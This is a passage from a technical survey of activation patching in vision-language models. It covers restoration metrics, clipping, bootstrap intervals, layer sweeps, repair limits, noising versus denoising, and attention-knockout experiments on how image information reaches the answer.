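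The choice of metric also affects which tokens appear important. In Zhang and Nanda's factual-recall experiment, with the subject replaced by a similar one, patches at the subject's last token had 4.33 times the total effect of patches at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Someone using only probability would find much stronger support for the idea that the last token is special.

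The undivided margin gain, often called the indirect effect, avoids small denominators. But a gain of 5 could close half of a clean-corrupted gap of 10 or all of a gap of 5, and gains may not be comparable between models with different logit scales.

Without division, the score's sign also depends on which answer's logit is subtracted from the other's. Liu and colleagues asked five models whether objects were present in photographs, and restored components that support correct answers. They subtracted the incorrect answer's logit from the correct answer's, even when the clean run was wrong. The models' average effects ranged from 0.13 to 1.59 when the clean run was right, and from −1.08 to −0.07 when it had reported an object that wasn't there. They explain that restoring a component in the second group moves the model towards its clean answer, which is false.

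Dividing the indirect effect by the gap hides the effect's sign when both are negative. Suppose the correct-minus-incorrect margin is −3 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and −2 after the patch. The indirect effect is −2 and the gap is −3, so the restoration score is 0.67. That score correctly indicates that the patch moved the model two-thirds of the way back to the clean run, but not that the clean run was wrong.

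Some studies divide a patch's gain by the gain from a reference patch instead of by the gap. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, the reference patch restores the final token's vector after every remaining layer. The score therefore compares a smaller intervention with a strong one at the same position. But if the reference patch gains only 3 out of a gap of 10, a patch that matches it scores 1 while closing only 30% of the gap. Scores above 1 can occur here too, because another patch may gain more than the reference.

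The fraction of examples in which the answer changes is the easiest measure to interpret. A value of 0.33 means that patching a component changed the model's top answer, for example from red to blue, in 33% of examples. Lietzow and colleagues report this fraction alongside a restoration score based on logit differences. The two measures complement each other because a mean restoration score of 0.5 could come from moving every pair halfway or from fully restoring half of the pairs and leaving the rest unchanged.

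The count can mislead when many components each contribute a little. Each one might move the margin by 1 when changing the answer takes 4, so patching them one at a time changes no answers. But if a run is already close to a tie, patching one of them could change the answer and make that component appear solely responsible. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer continuous measures for exploration and consider accuracy better suited to testing a finished account of how a model works.

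An experimenter with no particular pair of answers in mind can compare all the model's output probabilities with those of the clean run. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It is affected by changes in the probability of any answer, including answers that have nothing to do with the chart. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating several measures, since this takes little compute compared with running the model. When the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

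### Clipping

Salazar and colleagues compute their score from the probability of the donor's answer and clip it to the range 0 to 1. They explain that values outside this range occasionally arise from numerical instability, for instance when the gap is extremely small. Niu and colleagues do not clip their margin-based scores.

Clipping matters less for probabilities than for margins. If the clean answer has a probability of 0.98 in the clean run and 0.02 in the corrupted run, the score can only range from −0.02 to 1.02, so clipping barely changes it. Margins have no such limits, and clipping their scores would make the heads that scored −0.28 in Gemma3-4B appear to have no effect.

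Clipping also biases averages. If half of the pairs score −0.2 and half score 0.2, the patch has no overall effect, but clipping raises the mean from 0 to 0.1. Near full restoration, clipping lowers the mean, so scores of 0.8 and 1.2 average 0.9 instead of 1. In the earlier example with ten pairs, clipping pair C's score from 3 to 1 would lower the mean from 0.75 to 0.55. That is closer to the typical score of 0.5, but pair C would still count as a complete restoration, and a reader could not tell that its gap was tiny.

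### A low score with perfect accuracy

A restoration score and an accuracy figure can differ widely if they are computed over different sets of allowed answers. Salazar and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-4B pictures of a single shape at the top, bottom, left or right, and asked for the shape's location in one word. They then ran the model on a noise image while restoring the clean states of the question's tokens. The average restoration score was 0.08, but accuracy was 100%.

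Accuracy was computed from the four permitted words alone, with the most probable of them taken as the model's answer. The restoration score used the correct word's probability among all the words the model could produce. In 399 of the 400 patched runs, the most probable word overall was "center", which was not one of the four. Because "center" had most of the probability, the correct word's probability remained low, even though it was always higher than those of the other three permitted words.

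"Center" was also the model's first choice in 184 of the 400 clean runs. In the other 216, its first choice was "left" or "right", never "top" or "bottom". So for nearly half of the pictures, the model would not have written the answer that the experiment treated as clean. That answer's probability in those runs must have been below 0.5, which also makes the gap in the denominator smaller.

The patch therefore restored information about the shape's location but not the model's tendency to report it in the expected words. A margin between the correct word and another permitted word would have been positive in all 400 patched runs and would not have revealed that the model was about to answer "center". When Salazar and colleagues listed the permitted words in the prompt, the restoration score rose to 0.80 and accuracy stayed at 100%.

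For questions about the relation between two objects in photographs, by contrast, the restoration score was higher than accuracy, at 1.00 against 94.9%. This is possible because the correct word can return to its clean-run probability while another permitted word remains more probable.

Counting the model's top answers reveals such cases. In experiments with pairs of ordinary images, Salazar and colleagues recorded how often the top answer matched the donor's, matched the receiver's or matched neither. Other answers were usually uncommon, and they became rarer still when the prompt listed the options. The "center" result thus seems to be an exception among their experiments, but the restoration score alone would not have revealed it.

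### Uncertainty

Scores vary from chart to chart, so an average of 500 scores is uncertain. Niu and colleagues estimated this uncertainty with the bootstrap, a common method. They drew 500 queries at random from their 500, allowing repeats, and computed their mean score. They did this 5,000 times and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the means.

Two regions of a bar were compared by subtracting one score from the other within each query, then applying the bootstrap to the differences. Some charts give high scores for both regions and some give low scores for both, and subtraction removes this shared variation. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gap between the changed band and the unchanged body is 0.455, with a 95% interval from 0.430 to 0.478. For 89.6% of the queries, the band scored higher than the body in both models and with both of Qwen's rules for selecting tokens.

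Queries from the same chart share colours, labels and an axis, so treating them as independent can make an interval too narrow. Niu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis but resampled whole charts, with all their queries. The interval hardly changed, running from 0.431 to 0.478, as expected, because the 500 queries came from 417 charts and no chart supplied more than two. Their axis queries came from only 307 charts, with up to seven from one chart, so resampling by chart is more important there.

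The same caution applies whenever an experiment reuses a picture. *Projective Steering* uses each image in a pair once as the clean input and once as the corrupted one, and asks about the two objects in both orders. The four resulting comparisons share one pair of images, so a bootstrap should resample them as a unit. For a ratio of sums, the bootstrap should also recompute the denominator in each resample, as *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* does, because the total gap varies with the sample.

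Choosing the layer with the highest measured score also biases that score upward. Suppose all 28 layers of a model have a true score of 0.5, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.03. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 28 measured scores would average about 0.56. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar errors, which reduces the effect, but the highest score is still likely to be too high.

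The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of inputs and measure its score on another. When patching the legend's image tokens, Niu and colleagues selected the layer with the highest mean score on 100 pilot queries, then tested it on 400 queries about different charts. On these new queries, the selected layer scored 0.967 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.910 in InternVL3.5-8B.

Testing many components creates a similar problem. Liu and colleagues tested the attention and MLP output of every layer, which makes 72 components in the 36-layer Qwen3-VL-8B. At the usual 5% significance level, three or four of these would appear important by chance even if none were. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the components it selects, and also required a minimum effect size. They then used 100 new samples to choose the settings for their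 intervention and another 400 to evaluate it.

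## Restoration by layer and by token group

A restoration score describes a patch at one site. In a sweep, the experimenter repeats the patch at one site after another, with the same pairs and positions, and plots the scores against depth. For the two charts, the experimenter could patch the tokens at the top of the bar in several layers of the vision encoder, then at the projected site, then after each of the 28 language layers. Each point requires a separate patched run for every pair, so sweeping the 28 language layers with 500 pairs takes 14,000 runs.

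### How to read the curve

Suppose the experimenter replaces the activations of all image tokens after layer 10 with those from the clean run. Later layers then receive information from the clean image, while the text positions keep what they have already absorbed from the corrupted one. The restoration score shows whether the clean image tokens or the corrupted information in the text positions has more influence on the answer.

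The inserted vectors contain everything the first ten layers added at those positions, so a high score after layer 10 doesn't show that layer 10 did anything important. The bar's tokens might already have encoded the height at the projected site.

If restoration drops from 0.9 after layer 10 to 0.2 after layer 14, then between those layers the text positions took up most of the information that decides the answer. From then on, patching in clean image tokens alone is not enough to recover the answer.

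Image tokens may still contain information about the answer at layers where restoring them rarely repairs it. Bhutani and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the answer from the average of a model's image-token vectors. At the deepest layer they tested, restoring the image tokens repaired at most 1.2% of the answers in any of five models, but the probes were 79–89% as accurate on degraded images as on clean ones.

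### Inside the vision encoder

A sweep can start in the vision encoder, before the image reaches the language model. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues introduced FUGU, a set of 3,968 questions about scatter plots with one to 16 points. The questions cover the number of points, a point's coordinates, the distance between two points, the highest or lowest point, and the mean. They patched the encoders of Llama-3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B, and counted how often the answer changed to the donor's.

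At each encoder layer, each patch replaced the tokens covering the data points, all the other tokens, or every token in the layer. When a point moves between the clean and corrupted plots, the patch has to cover both its old and new positions. Otherwise the patched plot would show the point twice or not at all.

As information spread across tokens in deeper layers, patching the data-point tokens became less effective relative to replacing the whole layer, while the effect of patching the other tokens held steady or grew. Replacing the whole layer always worked better than patching either group alone, so the answer came to depend on both groups. A low score for a region at the projected site may therefore mean that the encoder has already spread the relevant information beyond that region.

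Tartaglini and colleagues then used probes to find out why the models misread coordinates. When asked to list the points in a plot, LLaVA-OneVision gave the right coordinates at most 60% of the time, and only 20% of the time for crowded plots. But probes could read the position of every point from the encoder with 100% accuracy in all three models. In the language model, probe accuracy dropped sharply for LLaVA-OneVision and never reached the encoder's level for Llama-3.2. It stayed fairly high throughout for InternVL3, which listed coordinates almost perfectly.

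They conclude that the main bottleneck is the handoff from the encoder to the language model. Their evidence comes from the probes and from another experiment, in which supplying the correct coordinates as text substantially improved the answers of Llama-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision. The patching results don't test this conclusion directly, since all the patches were in the encoder. A drop in probe accuracy could also mean that the language model stores the coordinates in a form that a linear probe can't read.

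### Image tokens, question tokens and the final token

An experimenter can also sweep the text positions in the language model. Salazar and colleagues patched the image tokens, the question tokens and the final token separately to find out how visual information reaches the answer. It could go straight from the image tokens to the final token or pass through the question tokens first.

They used three tasks:

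- Recognition asks what an object is.
- Relations asks where one object is relative to another.
- Localisation asks where an object is in the image.

Each task has 400 synthetic images of coloured shapes on a three-by-three grid, and the two images in a pair differ only in the shape or its position. For relations and localisation in photographs, each pair is a photograph and its mirror image, which turns "left" into "right". For recognition, the two photographs in a pair show different objects but share a question, such as "What is the person holding?"

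The question is the same in both runs, so its tokens have identical vectors when they enter the language model, and patching them there changes nothing. If patching them after a later layer changes the answer, their vectors must contain information from the image by that layer.

In the first experiment, Salazar and colleagues replaced the question's tokens after every layer at once with those from a run on the donor's image. Qwen3-VL-4B still had the receiver's image, so its answer could follow either image.

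| Task | Images | Pairs | Answer follows question tokens | Answer follows image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 200 | 0% | 100% |
| Recognition | Photographs | 61 | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Relations | Synthetic | 200 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Relations | Photographs | 959 | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Localisation | Synthetic | 200 | 0% | 100% |
| Localisation | Photographs | 1,770 | 89.9% | 10.1% |

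They then patched one layer at a time. For recognition, patching the image tokens stayed effective deep into the network, and patching the question's tokens had no effect at any layer. Information about the object's identity seems to pass directly from the image tokens to the final token in the later layers.

For relations, patching the image tokens worked in the early layers, patching the question's tokens in the middle layers, and patching the final token in the late layers. Once the question's tokens had the information, patching the image tokens no longer changed the answer. *Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* (2026) cites another patching study in which image states also stopped affecting spatial answers after the middle layers.

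Localisation was direct for the shapes but went through the question's tokens for the photographs, where patching those tokens in the middle layers restored nearly the whole effect. Salazar and colleagues suggest that because a photograph contains other objects, the model may first have to find the one in the question. This is plausible, but the two sets of images also differ in other ways. For example, the photograph pairs involve only left and right, and mirroring a photograph moves everything in it. Adding distracting shapes to the synthetic images would test this explanation more directly.

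#### Listing the possible answers

These results come from prompts that asked for a one-word answer without giving options. When the prompt listed the permitted answers, as in "Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle", patching the question's tokens had a substantial effect on recognition in several middle layers. It often switched the model's top answer to the donor's, which it had never done for the shapes without the list. The model's accuracy was 98–100% with either prompt, so a change in difficulty doesn't explain the difference.

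A likely reason is that the option words come after the image and can attend to it, so the word that matches the object may pick up information about what the object is. Salazar and colleagues patched all the text tokens together, so they did not test this. Patching only the option words would help settle the question.

Neither listing the options nor rewording the question changed the main route for relations or localisation. Across four phrasings, including the original, the answer followed the question's tokens in 86.5–98% of relation pairs and in 84–94% of localisation pairs with photographs.

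#### Other models

InternVL3.5-4B showed the same pattern as Qwen3-VL-4B, with somewhat lower scores for the question's tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B differed only in that localisation went through the question's tokens for the synthetic shapes as well as for the photographs. Its results for relations between shapes are weak evidence, because it answered only 28.5% of those questions correctly, compared with 24.8% with no image.

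The 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL followed the same routes as the 4B version. The largest difference was in the 8B model, where the answer followed the question's tokens in 79.5% of the synthetic relation pairs instead of 98%.

### The repair limit

The depth at which image tokens stop mattering thus depends on the question and the prompt. It also depends on the model, and Bhutani and colleagues compared seven models on the same questions. Let *R*(ℓ) be the share of failed answers that come back when all the clean image tokens replace the degraded ones after layer ℓ, and let *R*(in) be the share that come back when the same patch is made at the language model's input. The repair limit is

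$$\ell^{*} = \min\left\{\ell : \frac{R(\ell)}{R(\text{in})} < 0.5\right\}$$

Bhutani and colleagues interpolate between the layers they tested, so the decimals in the table are estimates. For example, if the ratio is 0.7 after layer 8 and 0.3 after layer 12, the repair limit is 10. All values come from MMBench, the set of 591 multiple-choice questions they also used to rank tokens.

| Model | Language layers | Grey-image crossing | Repair limit, eight layers tested | Repair limit, every nearby layer tested | Share of depth |
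|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 9.25 | 9.52 | 10.03 | 31% |
| Idefics3-8B | 32 | 7.68 | 10.62 | 10.56 | 33% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 40 | 11.29 | 15.01 | 15.60 | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 9.14 | 12.35 | 12.95 | 40% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 14.44 | 16.51 | 17.38 | 48% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 10.78 | 14.20 | 14.09 | 50% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 21.00 | 28.59 | 26.39 | 55% |

The last column uses the finer sweep. LLaVA reaches its limit less than a third of the way through the language model, while Gemma reaches it past the halfway point. Gemma's estimate fell by 2.2 layers in the finer sweep because the coarse sweep included no layers between 24 and 36. Gemma's limit also depends on the question set, and was 22.37 on GQA. For the other six models, the limits on the two question sets differed by at most 1.46 layers.

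At the first layer tested, restoring the image tokens repaired 92–100% of the failed answers, and restoring everything after the image repaired 1–3%. At the last layer tested, these figures were 0–2% and 99–100%, respectively. However, "everything after the image" includes the final token, so the curve for this group would rise to 100% whether the information went through the question or straight to the final token. The curve therefore can't distinguish between the two routes found by Salazar and colleagues.

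All of these questions also listed their options in the prompt. Listing options moved recognition towards the question's tokens in Qwen3-VL-4B, so image tokens might remain useful for longer when a model has to name an object without being given options. Bhutani and colleagues did not test open-ended answers.

#### Predicting the limit from clean photographs

Measuring a repair limit requires clean and degraded versions of many photographs, and the model must fail on the degraded ones. Bhutani and colleagues tried to predict the limit from clean photographs alone. Using their grey-image replacements, they found the first layer at which *B*, the share of image-dependent answers that survive, reached 0.5 (the "grey-image crossing" in the table). By that layer, the text positions have usually taken up enough information from the image to answer without it.

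In every model, the crossing came before the repair limit. To predict one model's limit, the researchers calculated the lag between the two as a share of depth in each of the other six models, averaged the shares, converted the average to layers in the remaining model, and added it to that model's crossing. For Mistral Small 3.1, which has 40 layers, the average lag of 9% equals 3.6 layers. The predicted limit is therefore 11.3 + 3.6 = 14.9, compared with a measured limit of 15.0.

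The grey-image prediction had an average error of 1.53 layers across the seven models. Assuming that each model's limit falls at the average relative depth of the other six gave an error of 3.65 layers. The grey-image prediction was better for all seven models. On GQA, the errors were 1.53 and 3.08 layers, respectively.

Much of the grey-image prediction's accuracy comes from correcting for the lag. Without that correction, the grey-image crossing misses the repair limit by 3.32 layers on average, little better than the simple assumption. The lag ranges from 0.27 layers in LLaVA to 7.59 in Gemma, and the predictions for those two models were the worst, with errors of 3.0 and 3.8 layers. When Bhutani and colleagues lowered the threshold from 50% to 25%, the grey-image prediction on GQA became slightly worse than the simple assumption.

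#### Donors made from restored photographs

Noisy photographs rarely come with a clean copy outside an experiment, so Bhutani and colleagues also made donors with Restormer, a neural network that removes noise from a photograph without seeing the clean original. They tested these donors on noisy photographs that a clean donor could repair at the language model's input.

| Restored image tokens inserted | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
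|---|---|---|
| At the language model's input | 56.5% repaired | 70.1% repaired |
| Before the repair limit (layer 8 or 10) | 39.1% | 68.7% |
| After the repair limit (layer 12 or 18) | 0% | 9.0% |

Patching from the restored photographs stopped helping at about the same depth as patching from the clean ones, so this depth limit doesn't depend on having perfect donor states. The experiment doesn't provide a better way to fix noisy images. Giving the model the restored photograph directly repaired exactly the same share of answers as patching at the input, as expected, because both supply the same image tokens.

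### Legend, bar and axis

Niu and colleagues patched separate regions of a chart instead of the whole image. They patched each region's tokens at the projected site and then after each language layer.

Comparing regions this way raises a difficulty, because some patches restore much more than others from the start. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a legend patch begins near full restoration and a patch of the axis begins lower, so the axis would cross any fixed threshold sooner even if both faded at the same rate. Niu and colleagues therefore divided each query's scores by its score at the first language layer:

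$$\rho_\ell = \frac{R_\ell}{R_0}$$

This retention starts at 1 for every region. The half-life is the depth at which average retention falls to 0.5. A second measure, the average retention over the whole depth of the language model, uses the entire curve.

Restoration from the legend faded first in both models. Averaged over depth, retention for the changed band at the top of the bar was 0.17 higher than for the legend in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.26 higher in InternVL3.5-8B. The models may use the legend early to work out which colour the question refers to. Consistent with this, patching the series name in the question restored the answer in the middle layers, where legend patches had become weak.

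The order of the bar and the axis is less clear because it differs between models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 27, patches of the bar reached their half-life around layers 16–17 and patches of the axis at layer 22. In InternVL3.5-8B, the axis reached its half-life at layer 23 of 35 and the bar at layer 24. These results do not establish that models first measure the bar and then apply the scale, and Niu and colleagues do not claim a universal order.

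A half-life also does not mark the layer at which a model reads the bar. By the time a single region is patched, its information may have moved to other image tokens as well as to the text. For instance, a token in the body of the bar might already hold the corrupted height, and later layers could still read it there. So half-lives for regions are not directly comparable with the repair limits of Bhutani and colleagues, who replaced every image token and counted corrected answers.

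The curves varied less in shape than in height. The 3 by 3 blocks raised Qwen's scores at the projected site but left its layer profiles almost unchanged, with an average correlation of 0.995. After Niu and colleagues rescaled the two models' depths, the models' average profiles were also similar, with correlations of 0.95 for the changed band, 0.93 for the legend and 0.80 for the axis.

### Patching several layers at once

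Some experimenters patch a window of neighbouring layers together, in case a computation is spread over several of them. This is especially useful when patching the outputs of single components. One MLP adds only a small part of the residual stream, so restoring its output alone may have little effect even if MLPs matter.

Basu, Grayson and colleagues' *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) is an early example of restoration in models with image tokens in the prompt. They asked LLaVA-7B factual questions about photographs, such as which city a building is in. They first added noise to the image tokens, but with 576 noisy tokens, restoring layers did little to recover the answer. They then changed the question instead of the photograph, for example by replacing "this building" with "Taj Mahal", and restored the MLP or attention outputs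 of one window of layers at a time.

The MLPs in layers 1–4 of LLaVA had the largest effects, while in a text-only model with the same language backbone the largest effects were in layers 4–7. A single layer was enough to show an effect in LLaVA, though windows of three layers gave more consistent results. The text-only model needed a window of at least five. When a question combined a clue in the image with one in the text, such as a director's face and a year, LLaVA needed a window of at least six.

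Basu and colleagues conclude that vision-language models retrieve facts in earlier layers than text-only models do. Their clean and corrupted runs differ only in the question, so patching the image tokens would change nothing, and the experiment gives limited evidence about the image's role. The early effects may also partly reflect the processing of the replaced words.

For the residual stream, a window sometimes adds nothing. Suppose an experimenter patches every image token after layer 10 in a model that reads the image first. The image tokens can't attend to the question, so from then on they develop exactly as they did in the clean run. Replacing them again after layers 11 and 12 would insert the vectors they already have. (Models like Qwen3-VL, which add image features in their first few layers, are an exception in those layers.)

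Patching a window of layers does make a difference when the patched tokens can read from corrupted ones. The question's tokens, for example, keep attending to the receiver's image after a patch, and a window replaces whatever they take up from it. Salazar and colleagues repeated their sweep of these tokens with three-layer windows and found the same routes for each task. The tokens of a single chart region can likewise read from the rest of the chart. Niu and colleagues used windows of two and four layers, which generally raised restoration, but the legend's earlier decline remained.

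The patched model recomputes everything between the replacements, so a window's score is not the sum or average of its layers' scores. A wider window also makes it harder to say where the effect came from.

*Cumulative* sweeps patch a growing window of layers, starting from the first or the last. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses them to test how much image-token processing a model can do without. It replaces the attention and MLP outputs at those tokens with an average over image tokens, so the patch supplies no information about the particular picture. In early layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, patching with this average preserved the model's normal behaviour more consistently than patching with zeros, random noise or the output for a randomly chosen image token.

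## Patching in both directions, and backup routes

Most of the patches described so far copy clean states into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. The reverse, noising, copies corrupted states into a clean run. In the two-chart example, denoising the tokens at the top of the bar tests whether their clean states can restore the answer 20, while noising them tests whether the model can still answer 20 without those states.

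Heimersheim and Nanda treat denoising as a test of sufficiency and noising as a test of necessity. Both terms depend on the rest of the run. Denoising shows whether the patched states are enough when everything else is corrupted, while noising shows whether the model needs them when everything else is clean. The counterpart of the restoration score for noising is the share of the gap that the patch destroys:

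$$D = \frac{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{patched}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The same tokens can score high on one measure and near zero on the other.

### AND and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with an imaginary circuit in which components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. In the table, 1 is a component's clean value and 0 is its corrupted value.

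| A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B | How to get this combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Clean run |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Denoise A, or noise B |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Denoise B, or noise A |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Corrupted run |

Denoising starts from the bottom row. In the AND circuit, restoring A or B alone leaves C at 0, so the experimenter finds only C. Noising starts from the top row, where corrupting either A or B changes C to 0, so the experimenter finds all three components. The OR circuit reverses these results. Restoring either A or B changes C to 1, but corrupting only one of them leaves C at 1 because the other still works.

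| Circuit | Denoising one component at a time | Noising one component at a time |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Finds C, misses A and B | Finds A, B and C |
| OR | Finds A, B and C | Finds C, misses A and B |

Both patterns can occur in vision-language models. If one chart has a taller bar than another and doubled axis numbers, so that its answer is 50 instead of 20, the model needs both changes to reach 50. InternVL3.5 has two copies of an object, one in the tiles and one in the thumbnail, and these behave more like an OR circuit. Replacing both copies lowered the model's localisation score by more than the combined losses from replacing each one alone.

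In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. The corrupted prompts are random English words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words as necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean output reflects both words, so restoring it is enough, but restoring the head's output or the word "Peace" leaves the neuron's other input corrupted. A high restoration score at a late site therefore doesn't mean the earlier sites were unimportant.

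The result would change if the corrupted prompt kept "Peace" and replaced only "Nobel". The neuron would then lack just one input, and restoring the head would supply it. More generally, Heimersheim and Nanda note that small differences between prompts make denoising more sensitive, which usually helps, and make noising less sensitive, which also helps because noising tends to flag too much.

### When noising and denoising are the same patch

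Each middle row of the truth table has two descriptions, and the same is true of patches in a real model. Bhutani and colleagues show this by splitting the prompt into the prefix *P* before the image, the image positions *I*, and all the later text *T*, including the final token. The prefix can't attend to the image, so its states are the same in the clean and degraded runs. After any given layer, the two runs have these states:

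$$\text{clean: } [P, I_c, T_c] \qquad \text{degraded: } [P, I_d, T_d]$$

Noising all the image positions in the clean run replaces *I*<sub>c</sub> with *I*<sub>d</sub>. Restoring all the text positions in the degraded run replaces *T*<sub>d</sub> with *T*<sub>c</sub>. Both give

$$[P, I_d, T_c]$$

Noising the image and restoring the text give the remaining layers the same states, so the outputs are identical. The share of answers that survive noising the image must therefore equal the share that restoring the text repairs. Because these are the same measurement, one result cannot confirm the other.

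The argument extends to any set of positions *S*. Noising *S* at one layer gives the same states as denoising every position outside *S*, so the share of the gap destroyed is

$$D(S) = 1 - R(\text{all positions outside } S)$$

Noising the bar's tokens is therefore a different test from denoising them, because it amounts to restoring everything except the bar.

The identity holds for the whole residual stream at a single layer, but fails if the experimenter patches every layer. If the image tokens are noised at every layer of a clean run, the text tokens receive only degraded image information, so the result matches the degraded run. Restoring all the text states at every layer of a degraded run also restores the final token after the last layer, which reproduces the clean answer.

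### The redundancy band

As the patch moves to deeper layers, restoring the image tokens repairs fewer answers and restoring the text repairs more. Bhutani and colleagues compare the repair limit with the text crossing, the layer at which restoring the text starts to repair half of the answers. They call the distance between the two the redundancy band:

$$\delta_{\text{red}} = \ell^{*} - \ell_{\text{text}}$$

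| Model | Text crossing | Repair limit | Band, layers | Band, share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.71 | 10.03 | 1.32 | 4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 12.33 | 14.09 | 1.76 | 6% |
| Idefics3-8B | 8.57 | 10.56 | 1.99 | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 13.13 | 15.60 | 2.47 | 6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 14.10 | 17.38 | 3.29 | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.57 | 12.95 | 3.38 | 11% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 22.04 | 26.39 | 4.36 | 9% |

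Within the band, restoring either group alone repairs more than half of the answers. If the information for each answer moved from the image to the text at a single layer, the two shares would add up to 100% and both curves would cross 50% at the same layer. A band wider than zero therefore means that for some answers, either group is enough. The width describes the whole set of questions, so it doesn't show how many layers this holds for in any one question.

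This is the OR pattern. At a layer inside the band, denoising would make the image tokens look important, since restoring them repairs most failures, but noising would make them look unimportant, since corrupting them leaves most clean answers unchanged. In the card puzzles studied by Dai and colleagues, the pattern at block 24 was closer to AND, because restoring the image or the text alone repaired far fewer answers than restoring both.

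Bhutani and colleagues also used attention knockout, which blocks chosen positions from attending to others. In a clean run, they blocked attention from the text to the image from a given layer onwards, and found the earliest starting layer at which half of the image-dependent answers survived. On MMBench, this was layer 10.09 in LLaVA, 12.94 in Qwen2-VL and 22.25 in Gemma. The Qwen2-VL and Gemma values are close to the text crossing, as expected, since both tests measure whether the text has already taken up enough information. LLaVA's value is closer to its repair limit.

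### A noise image brings out a second route

Redundancy between image and text could also explain a puzzling result from Salazar and colleagues. Inserting the question's states at every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B almost never decided recognition answers when the receiver's image was ordinary, but usually restored them when the image was noise. In both cases, the researchers left the final token and the special tokens that mark conversation turns unpatched, so the final token still had to pick up the answer from elsewhere in the prompt.

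| Recognition task | Receiver's image | Answers that followed the inserted question states |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Another shape | 0% |
| Shapes | Noise | 100% |
| Photographs | Another photograph | 3.3% |
| Photographs | Noise | 81.9% |

The question's tokens evidently hold enough information to identify the object, but this information doesn't determine the answer when a clear image shows a different object. When the prompt listed the possible answers, recovery on photographs rose to 99.3%. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model normally reads the object's identity directly from the image tokens and can fall back on the question's tokens when the image contains nothing useful.

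However, the question's tokens might also contribute to normal answers without determining them. Suppose the image tokens add 10 to the margin for "circle" over "square" and the question's tokens add 4, for a total of 14. Replacing the question's states with those from an image of a square would change their contribution to −4 and lower the margin to 6. The model would still answer "circle" with a probability of 99.8%, so the probability-based restoration score that Salazar and colleagues use would be almost zero. A score based on margins would be 0.29. Their results show which source determines the answer when the two conflict, but a margin would be a better test of whether the other source is inactive.

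### Blocking each route

Salazar and colleagues also blocked the routes with attention knockout. Attention heads turn raw scores into weights that add up to 1. Setting a connection's raw score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to 1. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they blocked one type of connection at every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B.

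| Task | Images | Final token can't read image | Question can't read image | Final token can't read question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relations | Shapes | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Localisation | Shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Photographs | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations | Photographs | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localisation | Photographs | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

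Stopping the final token from reading the image directly barely affected any task, including recognition. On its own, this knockout might suggest that the direct route plays no part in recognition, but paired patching had suggested that it determines the answer. Stopping the question from reading the image did the most damage on relations and on localisation in photographs, the tasks in which paired patching had shown that information passes through the question.

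The last column is harder to explain, because stopping the final token from reading the question's tokens should hurt performance if relations depend on them. Salazar and colleagues suggest that information may pass through the special tokens, which they left unblocked, or that the model may switch to the direct route. The special tokens also complicate the first knockout, because they could read the image themselves and pass the information to the final token. The noise-image experiment is therefore better evidence that the question's tokens can serve as a backup. Blocking the direct route, the question's tokens and the special tokens in different combinations would help distinguish between these explanations.

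InternVL3.5-4B also recognised every shape under each knockout. But when the question tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B were blocked from attending to the image, shape recognition fell from 100% to 24.5%, exactly its accuracy without an image. Paired patching had indicated that this model, too, uses the direct route for recognition. A knockout can do more than close one route, because it changes everything computed from the blocked connection. Here, question tokens processed without image information may push the final token towards a wrong answer, even though it can still attend to the image.

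### Two studies with opposite conclusions

Earlier knockout experiments on LLaVA models had led to opposite conclusions about these routes. Neo and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 100 questions about objects, such as "What is on the bed?", and started its reply with "It is a". They blocked the final token from reading the object's image tokens and their immediate neighbours. Performance fell to 82% of its normal level when they blocked these connections in layers 15–24, to 89% in the late layers, and to 67% in all layers. Blocking them in the early layers had no effect. They inferred that the model extracts the object's identity directly from the image tokens in its middle to late layers. However, the model kept two-thirds of its performance when the connections were blocked in every layer, so other positions must also have supplied useful information.

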